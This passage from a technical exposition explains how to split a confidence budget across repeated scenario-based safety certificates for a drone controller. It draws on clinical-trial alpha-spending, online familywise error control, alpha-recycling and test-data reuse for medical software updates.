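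Tokmak and colleagues apply the schedule with exponent 2 to a priori certificates. In their robot-arm tuning, the certificates concern bounds on the measurement noise. At experiment t, the algorithm draws noise samples and takes the largest absolute value of each measured quantity as the bound. These maxima solve a scenario program with one variable per quantity. V_t is the probability that new noise exceeds the bound in at least one quantity, and the algorithm draws enough samples for the bound to be a certificate with confidence parameter β_t = 6β/(π²t²). Their theorem then states that

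$$\Pr\big(V_t>\varepsilon\ \text{for some } t\ge1\big)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{6\beta}{\pi^2t^2}=\beta.$$

The displayed formula in the proof has "for all t" inside the probability, but the next step takes a union over t, so the bad event must be that the bound fails for some t.

At each experiment, the algorithm computes confidence intervals for the controller's safety from the noise bounds of all the experiments so far, then intersects them with the earlier intervals. One bad bound can therefore cause errors for the rest of the tuning, so the bounds must hold at all iterations.

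Tokmak and colleagues assume the same noise distribution throughout. The union bound still applies if the distribution changes between renewals, provided that each program's scenarios come from the distribution its certificate is about.

### Alpha-spending in clinical trials

Medical statisticians also divide an error budget over time. A clinical trial typically tests one null hypothesis, that the treatment has no effect. A monitoring board looks at the accumulating results several times so that it can stop the trial early. If the board used the usual 5% threshold at every look, the overall chance of a false positive would be well above 5%. The first widely used corrections required a fixed number of equally spaced looks.

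The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which began in the late 1970s, did not fit that pattern because its board met by the calendar and not after equal numbers of deaths. DeMets and Lan (1994) recount in *Interim Analysis* that the board planned seven looks at the results of 3,837 patients and stopped the trial after the sixth, almost a year early. Critics also asked what would have happened to the thresholds if the board had wanted an extra meeting.

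Lan and DeMets responded with the alpha spending function α\*(t), which *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* traces to a 1983 paper. Here t is the fraction of the planned information collected so far, for instance the number of deaths divided by the number expected by the end. The function rises from 0 at the start to the total permitted error α at t = 1. At look k, the statistician chooses the threshold so that, if the treatment has no effect,

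$$\Pr(\text{a false positive at one of the looks } 1,\dots,k)=\alpha^*(t_k).$$

The statistician has to fix the spending function in advance, but not the number of looks or their dates. The Pocock-type function, α ln(1 + (e − 1)t), spends fairly evenly, while the O'Brien–Fleming-type function spends very little at first. Halfway through a two-sided trial with α = 0.05, the Pocock type has spent about 0.031 and the O'Brien–Fleming type about 0.003. Boards often prefer the O'Brien–Fleming type because early results rest on few patients, who may not be typical, and because it leaves the final threshold close to 0.05. The protocol in *Effect of Helicobacter pylori eradication on remnant stomach neoplasms after curative gastrectomy* uses this type with one interim look, testing at 0.003 halfway and at 0.049 at the end.

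These two levels add up to 0.052. Exceeding 0.05 is allowed here because the two looks share data, so their false positives often coincide. The gain grows with more looks. According to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Pocock's method allows a threshold of about 0.016 at each of five looks, compared with 0.010 for an equal split under the union bound.

### What carries over to recertification

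An operator who renews certificates cannot generally claim that gain. Each renewal may concern a new distribution, a new controller or both, and if the scenarios are fresh, the errors overlap too little to matter. In a trial, the null hypothesis is either true or false throughout, and the board usually stops the trial once the hypothesis is rejected. The drone's operator must test again after every certificate, and the new claim may be false even though the last one was true.

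The idea of spending by time instead of by count does carry over. Let B(t) be a function of elapsed time that starts at 0, never decreases and never exceeds β. A certificate computed at time t_k gets the budget that has accrued since the previous one:

$$\beta_k=B(t_k)-B(t_{k-1}).$$

The shares add up to the value of B at the latest renewal, so their total stays within β however many renewals there are. If the budget accrues evenly over ten years, a daily renewal gets β/3,650, with a logarithmic penalty of 8.2. If a storm prompts another renewal one hour after the last, it gets β/87,600, with a penalty of 11.4, so unscheduled renewals are feasible. For a deployment with no fixed end, B has to level off. One example is βt/(t + τ), which uses half the budget by time τ and the rest ever more slowly. The O'Brien–Fleming approach, which saves most of the budget for the end, requires a planned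 end.

Fresh scenarios also give the operator more freedom to choose dates than a monitoring board has. Stallard, Todd and colleagues (2020) state in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* that the timing of the looks must not depend on the results. However, DeMets and Lan report that with the two common functions, the overall error changes very little when a board sees a strong trend and more than doubles the frequency of its looks. They also cite a worst-case analysis in which someone who chooses the dates to exploit the procedure can double the error. The conditional union bound rules out any such inflation for an operator with fresh scenarios.

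Within a single certificate, the clinical method applies almost unchanged, since there the operator does test one claim on accumulating data. *Online control of the False Discovery Rate in group-sequential platform trials* combines the two levels for trials that test many treatments. Each treatment's hypothesis gets its own error level, and a spending function splits that level between an interim and a final analysis. (The rule for the first level limits the expected proportion of false discoveries, which is a weaker goal than avoiding all of them.)

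The drone's operator could likewise split a share of β_k = 10⁻⁶ between two looks. The first look uses half of the share and requires 283 flights without a failure. The second look, at 341 flights, uses the other half and allows one failure. By the union bound, the probability of a wrong certificate is still at most 10⁻⁶. A good drone with V = 0.01 gets its certificate 15% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the single test of 270 flights.

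## The extra samples that a deployment-wide guarantee needs

With the share β_k in place of β, the zero-failure test requires

$$N_k=\frac{\ln(1/\beta_k)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

scenarios, rounded up. For small ε, the denominator is close to ε, so N_k is roughly ln(1/β_k)/ε. A tenfold reduction in β_k at ε = 0.05 therefore costs the drone's operator only 45 more flights, whereas a tenfold reduction in ε at β_k = 10⁻⁶ takes the test from 270 flights to 2,757.

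An equal split among K certificates adds ln K to ln(1/β), so the extra cost per certificate is

$$\frac{\ln K}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With ε = 0.05 and a total β of 10⁻⁶, a year of hourly renewals adds 177 flights to each test, which brings it to 447. Planning for ten years instead of one brings it to 492. The other schedules convert in the same way:

| Schedule for β = 10⁻⁶ | First certificate | Last of year 1 | Last of year 10 |
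|---|---|---|---|
| No division (no deployment-wide guarantee) | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| Equal split over one year | 447 | 447 | nothing left |
| Equal split over ten years | 492 | 492 | 492 |
| Exponent 2 | 280 | 634 | 723 |
| Exponent 1.1 | 316 | 511 | 560 |
| Yearly blocks | 457 | 457 | 546 |

Of these, exponent 2 needs the most flights over a long deployment. The first certificate needs only 280, but the average over the first year is about 594.

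The equal split increases the number of samples by a fraction ln K / ln(1/β), whatever the value of ε. For a year of hourly renewals, the increase is 66% at β = 10⁻⁶ but 197% at β = 0.01, because the undivided test needs far fewer samples at the larger β. If the 447 clean flights that the equal split requires at β = 10⁻⁶ were used for a single certificate at that β, they would support a risk level of 0.030 instead of 0.05.

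Other corrections go inside the same logarithm. Alamo and colleagues show, for example, that the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate designs tested on the same samples. A workshop that tries 1,000 settings on one set of flights needs 405 flights to claim β = 10⁻⁶ for whichever setting it submits. If it repeats this every hour for a year, it needs 581 flights each time to keep that β for the whole year.

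### Certificates that come with the design

For a scenario program with d design variables, the sample size has to make the binomial sum from the 2008 theorem small enough. There is no simple exact formula for it, but Alamo and colleagues prove that it suffices to take

$$N\ge\frac1\varepsilon\left(\ln\frac1\beta+d-1+\sqrt{2(d-1)\ln\frac1\beta}\right).$$

They also give a simpler bound, which follows from a short argument. Write m for d − 1 and choose any number a > 1. Multiplying the i-th term of the binomial sum by a^(m−i) can't make it smaller, since i is at most m. Extending the sum to all N + 1 terms can't make it smaller either, and the binomial theorem then gives

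$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom Ni\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\;\le\;a^m\left(1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{a}\right)^N.$$

Setting a = e and solving for N shows that (1.59/ε)(ln(1/β) + d − 1) scenarios are enough. Calafiore quotes an older version with 2 in place of 1.59, and *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* uses that constant with d in place of d − 1. A numerical search can also find the smallest N that satisfies the original condition.

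For ten design variables and ε = 0.05, the methods give:

| Method | One certificate, β = 10⁻⁶ | Each of 8,760 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | 643 | 872 | 36% |
| Bound with the constant e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 | 722 | 1,010 | 40% |
| Bound with the square root | 772 | 1,044 | 35% |
| Bound with the constant 2 | 913 | 1,276 | 40% |

The increase is proportionally smaller than the 66% for a zero-failure test because part of the sample accounts for the design's free variables. In the square-root bound, ln(1/β) grows by 66%, the square root grows by 29%, and d − 1 stays the same. The design still needs more additional scenarios in absolute terms, 272 against 177, because the square root grows as well.

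The choice of formula can affect the sample size more than dividing the confidence budget among certificates does. The formula with the constant 2 requires 913 scenarios for a single certificate, while a numerical search gives 872 for each of 8,760 certificates, even with the deployment-wide guarantee included.

### Tests that tolerate failures, and estimates of the risk

The longer test is also harder to pass. For the drone with V = 0.01, the chance of passing falls from 6.6% with 270 flights to 1.1% with 447. The number of scenarios per test therefore understates how hard the guarantee is for the operator to obtain, unless the controller almost never fails.

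Allowing some failures restores the chance of passing but requires more flights. A test that allows up to nine failures in 643 flights has the same β of 10⁻⁶, and the drone with V = 0.01 passes it about 88% of the time. To keep both that pass rate and a total β of 10⁻⁶ over 8,760 certificates, the operator can allow up to 14 failures in 1,056 flights. Dividing the budget now adds 413 flights, or 64%.

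The sample size depends heavily on how far the controller is from the limit. With V = 0.04, the drone still satisfies ε = 0.05, but a single test at β = 10⁻⁶ needs roughly 15,000 flights to have an 88% chance of passing it. As V approaches ε, the required number of flights grows with the inverse square of the gap between them.

In their search for a design, Alamo and colleagues let the permitted number of failures grow with the attempt number. In an open-ended deployment, this approach comes to require far more flights per test than permitting no failures. With one additional failure permitted per ten attempts and an exponent of 2, their formula requires 22,940 flights for the last hourly test of the first year, compared with 634 for the zero-failure test.

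An engineer may instead want to estimate V from both sides. Hoeffding's inequality says that the failure rate in S independent scenarios differs from V by more than η with probability at most 2 exp(−2η²S). Estimating V to within η with confidence parameter β therefore takes

$$S\ge\frac{1}{2\eta^2}\ln\frac2\beta$$

scenarios. For η = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶ this is 72,544, and for each of 8,760 such estimates it is 117,934. Dividing the budget still adds only a logarithm, but every halving of η quadruples the number. Chamanbaz and colleagues contrast this inverse-square growth with their zero-failure test, where the number of samples is roughly proportional to 1/ε.

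Chamanbaz and colleagues compare two sequential algorithms for designing a controller for a hard disk's read/write head, with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶. The algorithm that allows no failures used an average of 348 validation samples in its final round, while the one that allows some used 1,820. But the second algorithm was faster, taking 600 seconds on average against 2,633, because it accepted a design after 2.5 rounds instead of 6 and solved smaller programs. With 153 design variables, the one-shot scenario program would have needed 5,240 scenarios, and they could not solve it. Which algorithm is preferable depends on whether the engineer is short of samples or computing time.

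### The total over a deployment

So far the counts have been per certificate. With an equal split, the total is K(ln(1/β) + ln K) / (−ln(1 − ε)), so K multiplies the whole expression and also appears inside a logarithm. For zero-failure tests over one year with a total β of 10⁻⁶:

| Renewals in the year | Flights per certificate | Total | Total if every certificate used β = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
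| 4 | 297 | 1,188 | 1,080 |
| 12 | 318 | 3,816 | 3,240 |
| 365 | 385 | 140,525 | 98,550 |
| 8,760 | 447 | 3,915,720 | 2,365,200 |

Going from monthly to hourly renewal multiplies the number of certificates by 730 and the flights per certificate by 1.4. Almost all of the extra flights come from renewing more often, and how often the operator needs to renew depends on the drift. The choice of schedule has a smaller effect. An exponent of 2 brings the hourly total to about 5.2 million flights.

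A simulator can supply that many samples, but a real fleet may not. At ten flights a day, the drones make 3,650 flights in a year, which is enough for thirteen certificates of 270 flights or eleven of 318. Monthly renewal takes twelve, so the operator no longer has enough flights for it once the budget is divided. An operator with too few samples has to renew less often, accept a higher ε, or use more of the budget on each certificate.

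### Stopping when the design turns out to be simple

The sample size for a scenario program allows for a solution that depends on d scenarios, but many designs depend on far fewer. Garatti, Carè and Campi, in *Complexity Is an Effective Observable to Tune Early Stopping in Scenario Optimization*, use this to reduce the number of samples needed. They call the number of support constraints the complexity of the solution. The engineer can compute the complexity from the sample, but cannot compute V that way.

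The algorithm fixes a list of sample sizes N₀, N₁, ..., N_d in advance. It solves the program with N₀ scenarios and stops if the solution has complexity 0. Otherwise it adds new scenarios until there are N₁, solves again, and stops if the complexity is at most 1. It continues in this way and stops at N_d at the latest, because a convex program never has more than d support constraints. It keeps all earlier scenarios and uses every one for the design, so it sets none aside for validation.

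If the engineer knew beforehand that the complexity would be j, the sample size for a program with j variables would be enough. N_j generally has to be somewhat larger because the stopping point depends on the data. In the simpler of the two methods for choosing the list, the formula divides β by d + 1, the number of points at which the algorithm might stop. The budget for a single certificate is therefore already split among these points, and again this increases the sample size only mildly because β enters through a logarithm.

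Garatti and colleagues prove that the final design has V > ε with probability at most β for any distribution of scenarios. They tested the algorithm on a simulated system of four masses joined by springs, with 77 design variables, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶. A one-shot program needs 2,498 scenarios. In 300 runs, the algorithm used 1,107 on average and always fewer than 1,295, and the true risk, which they could compute in simulation, was below 5% every time. The error probability of 10⁻⁶ rests on the proof, because 300 runs are too few to confirm it.

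The 56% saving is larger than the increase in sample size from many budget divisions, but it depends on the problem. For a fully supported program, the complexity is always d, so the algorithm may use slightly more scenarios than the one-shot method. One remedy is to assign part of β to the complexity-based bound and the rest to the ordinary bound, and use whichever sample size is smaller.

The guarantee covers one run. An operator who recertifies can rerun the algorithm each time with fresh scenarios and β_k in place of β, and the union bound then covers the series. However, the operator cannot interpret β as the chance of error given the observed complexity. Garatti and Campi show in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* that the data alone cannot support such a conditional claim, though a mild assumption about the distribution of the complexity makes one possible.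 The deployment-wide guarantee doesn't need such a claim, because its proof conditions only on what happened before the new scenarios were drawn.

### Repeating the design, and learning from earlier designs

Calafiore's repetitive scenario design also reduces the size of each program. It solves a program that is too small to be reliable, checks the solution, and draws new scenarios if the solution fails the check. Suppose the program has only a 60% chance of producing a design with V ≤ ε. With a perfect check, the procedure would need at most 1.67 rounds on average and would finish within 23 rounds with probability above 1 − 10⁻⁹. For ten variables and ε = 0.05, about 210 scenarios per program are enough for that 60% chance, while a one-shot design at β = 10⁻⁶ needs 643.

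No perfect check exists in practice, so Calafiore also analyses a randomized check that tests the design on further samples. Garatti and colleagues point out that such schemes lower the computational burden but often use more scenarios in total than the one-shot program. The schemes suit an operator with a fast simulator and a slow optimizer. The procedure ends with one accepted design, however many rounds it takes, so its analysis covers a single certificate.

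Over a long deployment, experience with earlier problems can help choose the sample size for similar ones. Berger and Jungers (2025), in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, consider a planner that repeatedly solves nearly the same problem, such as finding a path around moving obstacles. After each task, they record the sample size and the solution's risk. They fit a beta distribution to these records, with one unknown parameter θ that plays the role of the number of support constraints. The fitted distribution predicts how likely a program with N scenarios is to give V ≤ ε, and the next task uses the smallest N for which that probability reaches a target.

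They prove that if the problem does not change and always has exactly d support constraints, θ converges to d and the sample size eventually stays within one scenario of the optimum. This long-run result does not bound the number of errors made while learning. Their theory doesn't yet cover slowly changing problems, which the method is meant to handle.

The experiments go beyond what the proof covers. They all use ε = 0.1 and a target probability of 0.9, so β = 0.1 for each task. In a path-planning problem with moving obstacles, the method gave more weight to recent tasks and still met the target over 100 steps. It missed the target on one problem with 400 variables, where the number of support constraints varied widely between samples.

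Even when the method works perfectly, its target is far from a deployment-wide guarantee. At β = 0.1, an operator would expect 100 wrong certificates in 1,000 tasks. Lowering the target to 10⁻¹⁰ would not solve this, because the operator would then rely on the extreme tail of a fitted distribution, and a thousand observations are too few to check that tail.

The method also needs the risk of every solution. In the 400-variable problems, Berger and Jungers estimated it from 10,000 additional samples per task, and their analysis leaves out the effort of drawing such samples. Those samples could support a certificate, because they determine V to within 0.025 with an error probability below 10⁻⁵. The method's real benefit is less computation, for problems where solving a program with many constraints is much harder than checking a solution. An operator could let the learned rule choose the size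 of the program and then issue a certificate only after a fresh test at level β_k. A bad prediction would then lead to a refused certificate or an unnecessarily large program, and the guarantee would not depend on θ.

### Setting β near 10⁻¹⁰ and forgetting it

With so few extra samples needed, a spending schedule may not be worth the trouble. An engineer could use β = 10⁻¹⁰ for every certificate and never count them. Calafiore reports that values of β as low as 10⁻¹² are common in scenario design, and Garatti and colleagues describe 1 − 10⁻⁶ as "practical certainty".

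The arithmetic mostly supports this. A zero-failure test at ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻¹⁰ takes 449 flights, two more than if a total error probability of 10⁻⁶ were split equally across a year of hourly renewals. By the union bound, the chance of any wrong certificate in that year is at most 8.8 × 10⁻⁷, and the bound would take more than 11,000 years to reach 1%. A constant β is equivalent to an equal split over an unstated number of renewals K, and leaving K unstated is harmless for hourly renewal from a simulator.

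If a controller solves a new scenario program 100 times a second and counts each solution as a certificate, a β of 10⁻¹⁰ per certificate gives less protection. The bound on the probability that at least one certificate is wrong reaches 1% in under twelve days. An operator who renews quarterly for ten years needs only 342 flights per certificate for a total β of 10⁻⁶. Using 10⁻¹⁰ for each certificate would require 107 more flights each time, or nearly eleven days of the fleet's flying.

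Those extra days also weaken the certificate's claim when conditions drift. At ρ = 0.001 per day, the age of the data adds about 0.013 to the risk level for 270 flights and 0.022 for the 449 flights needed for β = 10⁻¹⁰. The smaller β makes the certificate more reliable, but the 449 flights therefore support only V ≤ 0.072.

The more serious objection is that β covers only sampling error. Suppose the simulator underestimates gusts, so that a controller with a true V of 0.08 has V = 0.001 in simulation. The controller passes a test of 449 simulated flights 64% of the time, and each pass yields a wrong certificate. Tightening β to 10⁻¹² lengthens the test to 539 flights, but the controller still passes 58% of the time. The same flaw in the simulator affects every certificate in the series.

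Underestimating the drift rate causes a similar problem. If ρ is actually 0.003 per day, the allowance for the 449 flights should have been 0.067 instead of 0.022, and every certificate that used 0.022 has a stronger guarantee than is justified.

In their work on robot-arm tuning, Tokmak and colleagues give a guarantee for all experiments at once, which assumes that the algorithm can sample from the true distribution of the measurement noise. For a broad class of light-tailed noise, they suggest a normal distribution as a conservative substitute and call this choice empirical. If the real noise had heavier tails than the substitute, all the noise bounds could be too small, however quickly the shares β_t shrank.

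Suppose the operator puts the chance of a seriously wrong simulator or drift rate at q. The chance of at least one wrong certificate is then at most

$$q+\beta,$$

where β is the total budget. With q = 1%, reducing β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁰ lowers this from 1.0001% to 1.00000001%. No spending schedule can reduce q, because it is not a separate risk for each certificate.

Evidence from outside the model can reduce it. In the gust example, the probability of at least one failure in 57 flights is 99% for real flights but only 5.5% in the simulator. Lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁰ requires 179 more simulated flights for every certificate, and none of them would reveal this mismatch.

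## Recovering, resetting and exhausting the budget

A spending schedule works only if the operator can lengthen the test as the shares shrink, and drift can prevent that. Suppose the operator now has a larger fleet that makes 500 flights a day and renews the certificate daily, but the weather changes so much overnight that only the current day's flights count. The strictest possible test is then 500 flights without a failure. A drone with V just above 0.05 passes it with probability 0.95^500, or about 7 × 10⁻¹², so the test cannot support a smaller share. Once the scheduled share falls below this value, the operator can't certify any drone at ε = 0.05, however safe it is.

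How soon this happens depends on the schedule. For β = 10⁻⁶:

| Schedule | Certificates before the share is too small | With daily renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 2 | 289 | under 10 months |
| Logarithmic | about 1,270 | 3.5 years |
| Exponent 1.1 | about 5,490 | 15 years |
| Equal split | about 137,000 | 376 years |

To get the last figure, the operator has to plan for 137,000 certificates from the start.

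Online testing has the same problem. Each attempt at a certificate tests the null hypothesis that V exceeds ε. Issuing a certificate rejects that hypothesis, and a wrong certificate is a false rejection. The deployment-wide guarantee therefore bounds the familywise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false rejection. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, coined the term "alpha-death" for the point at which the error budget is practically gone and no further rejections are possible. Xu and Ramdas (2021) explain in *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* that a spending schedule only draws its budget down, so the tests eventually reject almost nothing. In many statistical tests this happens gradually, because a strong enough effect can still meet a very small error level. A count of failures in 500 flights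 has a smallest attainable error level, so the drone can receive no more certificates after a definite date, when the level set by the schedule falls below that minimum.

More data would postpone the point at which certificates stop. Aharoni and Rosset (2013), in *Generalized Alpha Investing*, describe public databases that grow as researchers test more hypotheses on them, with the users sharing the cost of the new data. The drone would need 599 flights per test after ten years of daily renewal with exponent 2, and drift has ruled that out. The operator could instead let ε rise. With the same schedule, 500 clean flights still support ε = 0.060 after ten years and 0.068 after a century. Certificates could then be renewed indefinitely, with a slightly weaker guarantee each year.

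### Using the full budget until the first refusal

An operator who issues test-based certificates can avoid most of this shrinkage with fixed-sequence testing. Every test then uses the full budget β, and the operator permanently stops issuing certificates after the first refusal.

Even over thousands of tests at level β, the probability of issuing any wrong certificate is at most β. Only a bad controller, one with V above ε, can receive a wrong certificate. A refusal ends the series, so a wrong certificate can appear only if the first bad controller passes its test, which has probability at most β.

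To make this precise, let H_{k−1} contain everything that happened before attempt k, together with the controller x_k and the distribution P_k. The operator cannot see P_k, but it is settled before the new scenarios are drawn. Let τ be the first attempt at which the operator tests a bad controller. Whether τ equals k then depends only on H_{k−1}, and fresh scenarios give a bad controller at most a probability β of passing. Therefore

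$$\Pr(\text{any wrong certificate})\le\sum_{k\ge1}\Pr(\tau=k,\ x_k\text{ passes})\le\beta\sum_{k\ge1}\Pr(\tau=k)\le\beta.$$

The number of tests does not appear in the bound. The bound also holds if the operator redesigns the controller or the weather drifts in any way between tests.

With the full β = 10⁻⁶ available every day, the operator can permit up to five failures in the 500 flights. A drone with V = 0.001 then fails the test about once in 72,000 attempts, or roughly once in 200 years. But a drone with V = 0.005 first fails after 24 days on average, and one with V = 0.01 after less than three. Fischer, Bofill Roig and Brannath (2023), in *The Online Closure Principle*, mention an online version of fixed-sequence testing and consider it unsuitable for most applications, because one failed test ends the whole procedure.

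### Charging only for refusals

The operator can keep a reserve for restarts by dividing β into shares β₁, β₂, β₃, … that sum to at most β. The operator uses β₁ for every test up to and including the first refusal, then β₂ until the second refusal, and so on. A certificate leaves the current share unchanged.

The proof repeats the previous argument for each stretch between refusals. Let A_j be the event that the operator issues a wrong certificate while using β_j. This requires the first bad controller in that stretch to pass, which has probability at most β_j. Hence

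$$\Pr\Big(\bigcup_{j\ge1}A_j\Big)\le\sum_{j\ge1}\Pr(A_j)\le\sum_{j\ge1}\beta_j\le\beta.$$

With fresh scenarios, the expected number of wrong certificates also has an upper bound very close to β, because each further bad controller in the same stretch must pass too.

Fischer and colleagues call this rule closed alpha-spending and prove it valid for general hypotheses. They do not apply it to safety certificates, so the version for recertification is derived from their result, and the proof above extends it to controllers that the operator chooses during the deployment.

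How much it helps depends on the controller. The following table assumes shares with exponent 2, a constant V, and a test that uses all 500 flights and permits as many failures as the current share allows. It gives the average time until no certificate at ε = 0.05 is possible:

| Drone's V | Every attempt uses a share | Only refusals use a share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 289 days | 296 days |
| 0.005 | 289 days | 356 days |
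| 0.001 | 289 days | about 9,400 days (26 years) |

A drone with V = 0.01 gains almost nothing, although it is five times safer than required. Its tests often end in refusal, and refusals become more frequent as the shrinking shares make the tests harder.

Tian and Ramdas's ADDIS-Spending offers a way to avoid deducting from the budget when a good drone fails a test through bad luck. A drone with V = 0.05 has 25 failures in 500 flights on average, so one with six failures is probably good even if that is too many to pass the test. The method takes into account how close each test came to passing. In a simple version for the drone, the operator deducts nothing for a test with fewer than 25 failures and double the usual amount for any other.

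This is safe because a bad drone has at least 25 failures more than half the time. For a bad controller at attempt k, fresh scenarios give

$$\Pr(\text{pass}\mid H_{k-1})\le\beta_k\le 2\beta_k\Pr(\text{25 or more failures}\mid H_{k-1}).$$

Double charges are therefore at least as large, on average, as the probability of a wrong certificate, and the chance of any wrong certificate stays below β if the charges never total more than β. To allow for the doubling, the first share has to be half as large as before, and the test then permits four failures. The drone with V = 0.01 passes on 44% of days, and it can continue at that rate indefinitely because its chance of having 25 failures is about 10⁻¹⁰ per day.

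The full method can also ignore tests with very poor results, which helps when some controllers are far worse than the limit. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) extends the method to trials with interim analyses, so it could in principle be combined with tests that include two analyses of the flights.

### Which certificates can recover budget

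The proofs above need fresh scenarios for every attempt, because when windows overlap, a bad controller's chance of passing, given the past, can far exceed that attempt's share of the budget.

Closed alpha-spending tolerates overlap in one case. Suppose the controller never changes, and neither the drift nor the test dates depend on the flight log. The list of attempts at which V exceeds ε is then fixed in advance, though unknown. Every attempt on that list before the first wrong certificate ends in refusal. If the operator reaches the r-th attempt on the list with no wrong certificate so far, there have been at least r − 1 refusals, so the share is at most β_r, provided the shares never increase. A wrong certificate therefore requires the r-th attempt on the list to pass at level β_r or stricter, for some r. The union bound again gives a total of at most β, however the tests depend on one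 another.

This also requires that passing a stricter test implies passing a milder one. A zero-failure test on the most recent flights has this property, because if the last 500 flights were clean, so were the last 270. But the argument no longer applies if the operator repairs the drone after a refusal, because later attempts then depend on earlier results.

A priori certificates gain nothing from any of these rules. When an engineer designs a controller with a scenario program, the same scenarios determine both the design and whether it is bad. There is no bad controller beforehand that would have to pass a test, and no refusal can end the series. If every program uses the full β, the certificates' chances of error add up over the deployment. A cut-off on an a posteriori certificate makes refusals possible but does not solve the problem, because the design still comes from the scenarios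 that decide whether it passes. To recover budget, the engineer has to finish the design before testing it on separate scenarios.

### Closure and alpha-recycling

These rules are instances of a general method, the closure principle. For every set of null hypotheses, the procedure tests the claim that all hypotheses in the set are true, each time with error probability at most β. It may reject an individual hypothesis only if it rejects every set that contains it. One of these sets consists of exactly the true hypotheses, and the procedure must reject that set to reject any true hypothesis. The probability of any false rejection is therefore at most β.

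In the online setting, the operator has to make each decision without knowing the later hypotheses. Fischer and colleagues therefore add the condition that if the procedure rejects a set of hypotheses, it must also reject any larger set formed by adding later ones. They prove that every online procedure that controls the familywise error rate arises in this way, so one can look for better rules by improving the tests of the sets. Closed alpha-spending applies an ordinary spending schedule to each set, counting only the hypotheses in that set.

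Another way to recover budget is to pass a certificate's share on to later tests, which statisticians call alpha-recycling. In the simplest version of Tian and Ramdas's Online Fallback procedure, a successful test's whole level is added to the next test's own share. The procedure controls the familywise error rate under any dependence between the tests. With exponent 2, if every test succeeds, the level rises from 61% of the budget at the first test to 76% at the second and approaches 100%. But if the 101st test is the first to fail, the next one gets only its own scheduled share, about 0.006% of the budget, whereas closed alpha-spending would give it 15%.

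In typical scientific data, recycling makes little difference. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) says that Online Fallback usually improves only slightly on a spending schedule, except in extreme cases. Fischer and colleagues compared several procedures on 5,000 tests from a study that switches off mouse genes to see what they do, with a familywise error rate of 20%. With exponent 1.3, an ordinary schedule made 1,348 rejections and closed alpha-spending made 1,394. Their improved form of ADDIS-Spending made 1,434, 6% more than the ordinary schedule.

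Tian and Ramdas describe an extreme case in which a sequence begins with many false null hypotheses. Recertifying a good drone produces such a sequence, because the hypothesis that V exceeds ε is false every day. In the genetic data, most tests did not reject the null hypothesis, so there was little budget to recover, whereas a safe controller may pass thousands of tests in a row.

### Recycling with a reused test set

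Developers of medical software may be unable to collect a new test set for every update. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) study a developer who evaluates a series of modified models on the same test set and learns only whether each one passed.

Even these short answers leak information about the test set, because the developer can use them to choose the next model. But they also limit how many different models the developer could submit. Under a given strategy, the next model depends only on the sequence of passes and refusals so far. There is one possible first model, two second models and four third models, so T rounds involve at most 2^T − 1 candidates. A union bound over all of them holds whichever strategy the developer uses.

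For a drone in unchanging weather, all fifteen rounds can use the same test flights. Fifteen rounds involve at most 32,767 candidates, so a zero-failure test with a total β of 10⁻⁶ needs 473 flights, compared with 4,845 for fifteen separate tests that split β equally. Each additional round on the shared set adds only about 14 flights. Sharing the set requires that the results stay secret except for the pass or refusal, and that the old flights still represent present conditions.

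Feng and colleagues improve on the simple union bound with three designs:

- The first gives each possible model a share and passes a successful model's share on to the models that could follow it.
- The second also uses the correlation between tests. It groups the models that the developer would submit during a streak of refusals and tests them in order. If similar models tend to fail together, their errors overlap and the test can be less strict.
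- The third asks the developer to specify in advance how the model would be updated if no test results were available. The procedure uses these hypothetical models only for comparison. The more closely the submitted models resemble them, the less correction is necessary.

In one simulation, the developer started from the best possible model and tried to exploit a test set of 100 observations over 50 rounds. Accuracy was measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Testing every model at the 10% level led to the approval of at least one inferior model in 75% of runs. Measured accuracy rose by at least 0.02, while real accuracy fell by 0.025 on average. All the corrected procedures kept the chance of approving an inferior model to about 10%.

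A second simulation used 800 test observations, 15 rounds and mostly useful updates. On average, the plain union bound approved two models, and the three designs approved 4.5, 5 and 5.5. Recycling alone thus accounted for most of the gain. The ranking was the same for models that predict dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care, but the differences were smaller.

### Weaker promises for endless deployments

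An operator can avoid exhausting the budget by accepting a weaker guarantee, most simply by starting a new budget every year. The chance of a wrong certificate is then at most β in any calendar year, but over T years it can reach almost Tβ when Tβ is small. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, observe that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does something similar, since every clinical trial starts with a new error allowance.

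A yearly reset lets the operator use one year's budget in December and the next year's in January. A moving window prevents this by letting the operator reuse a share only when a full year has passed since the test that used it. The expected number of wrong certificates is then at most β in every twelve-month period, though the long-run total still grows in proportion to time.

Alpha-investing makes a different promise, about the proportion of certificates that are wrong. Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced it in 2008. As Aharoni and Rosset describe it, the tester starts with a small amount of wealth and pays for each unsuccessful test, but earns new wealth with each rejection. Xu and Ramdas give a related rule that is easier to analyse. If R is the number of certificates issued so far and f the permitted proportion, the error levels used so far may add up to at most f × max(R, 1). With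 M for the number of wrong certificates,

$$\mathbb{E}[M]\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k\beta_k\Big]\le f\,\mathbb{E}[\max(R,1)].$$

The expected number of wrong certificates is therefore at most a fraction f of the expected number issued, apart from an adjustment for when none are issued. This differs slightly from bounding the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of issued certificates that are wrong, which usually requires stronger assumptions.

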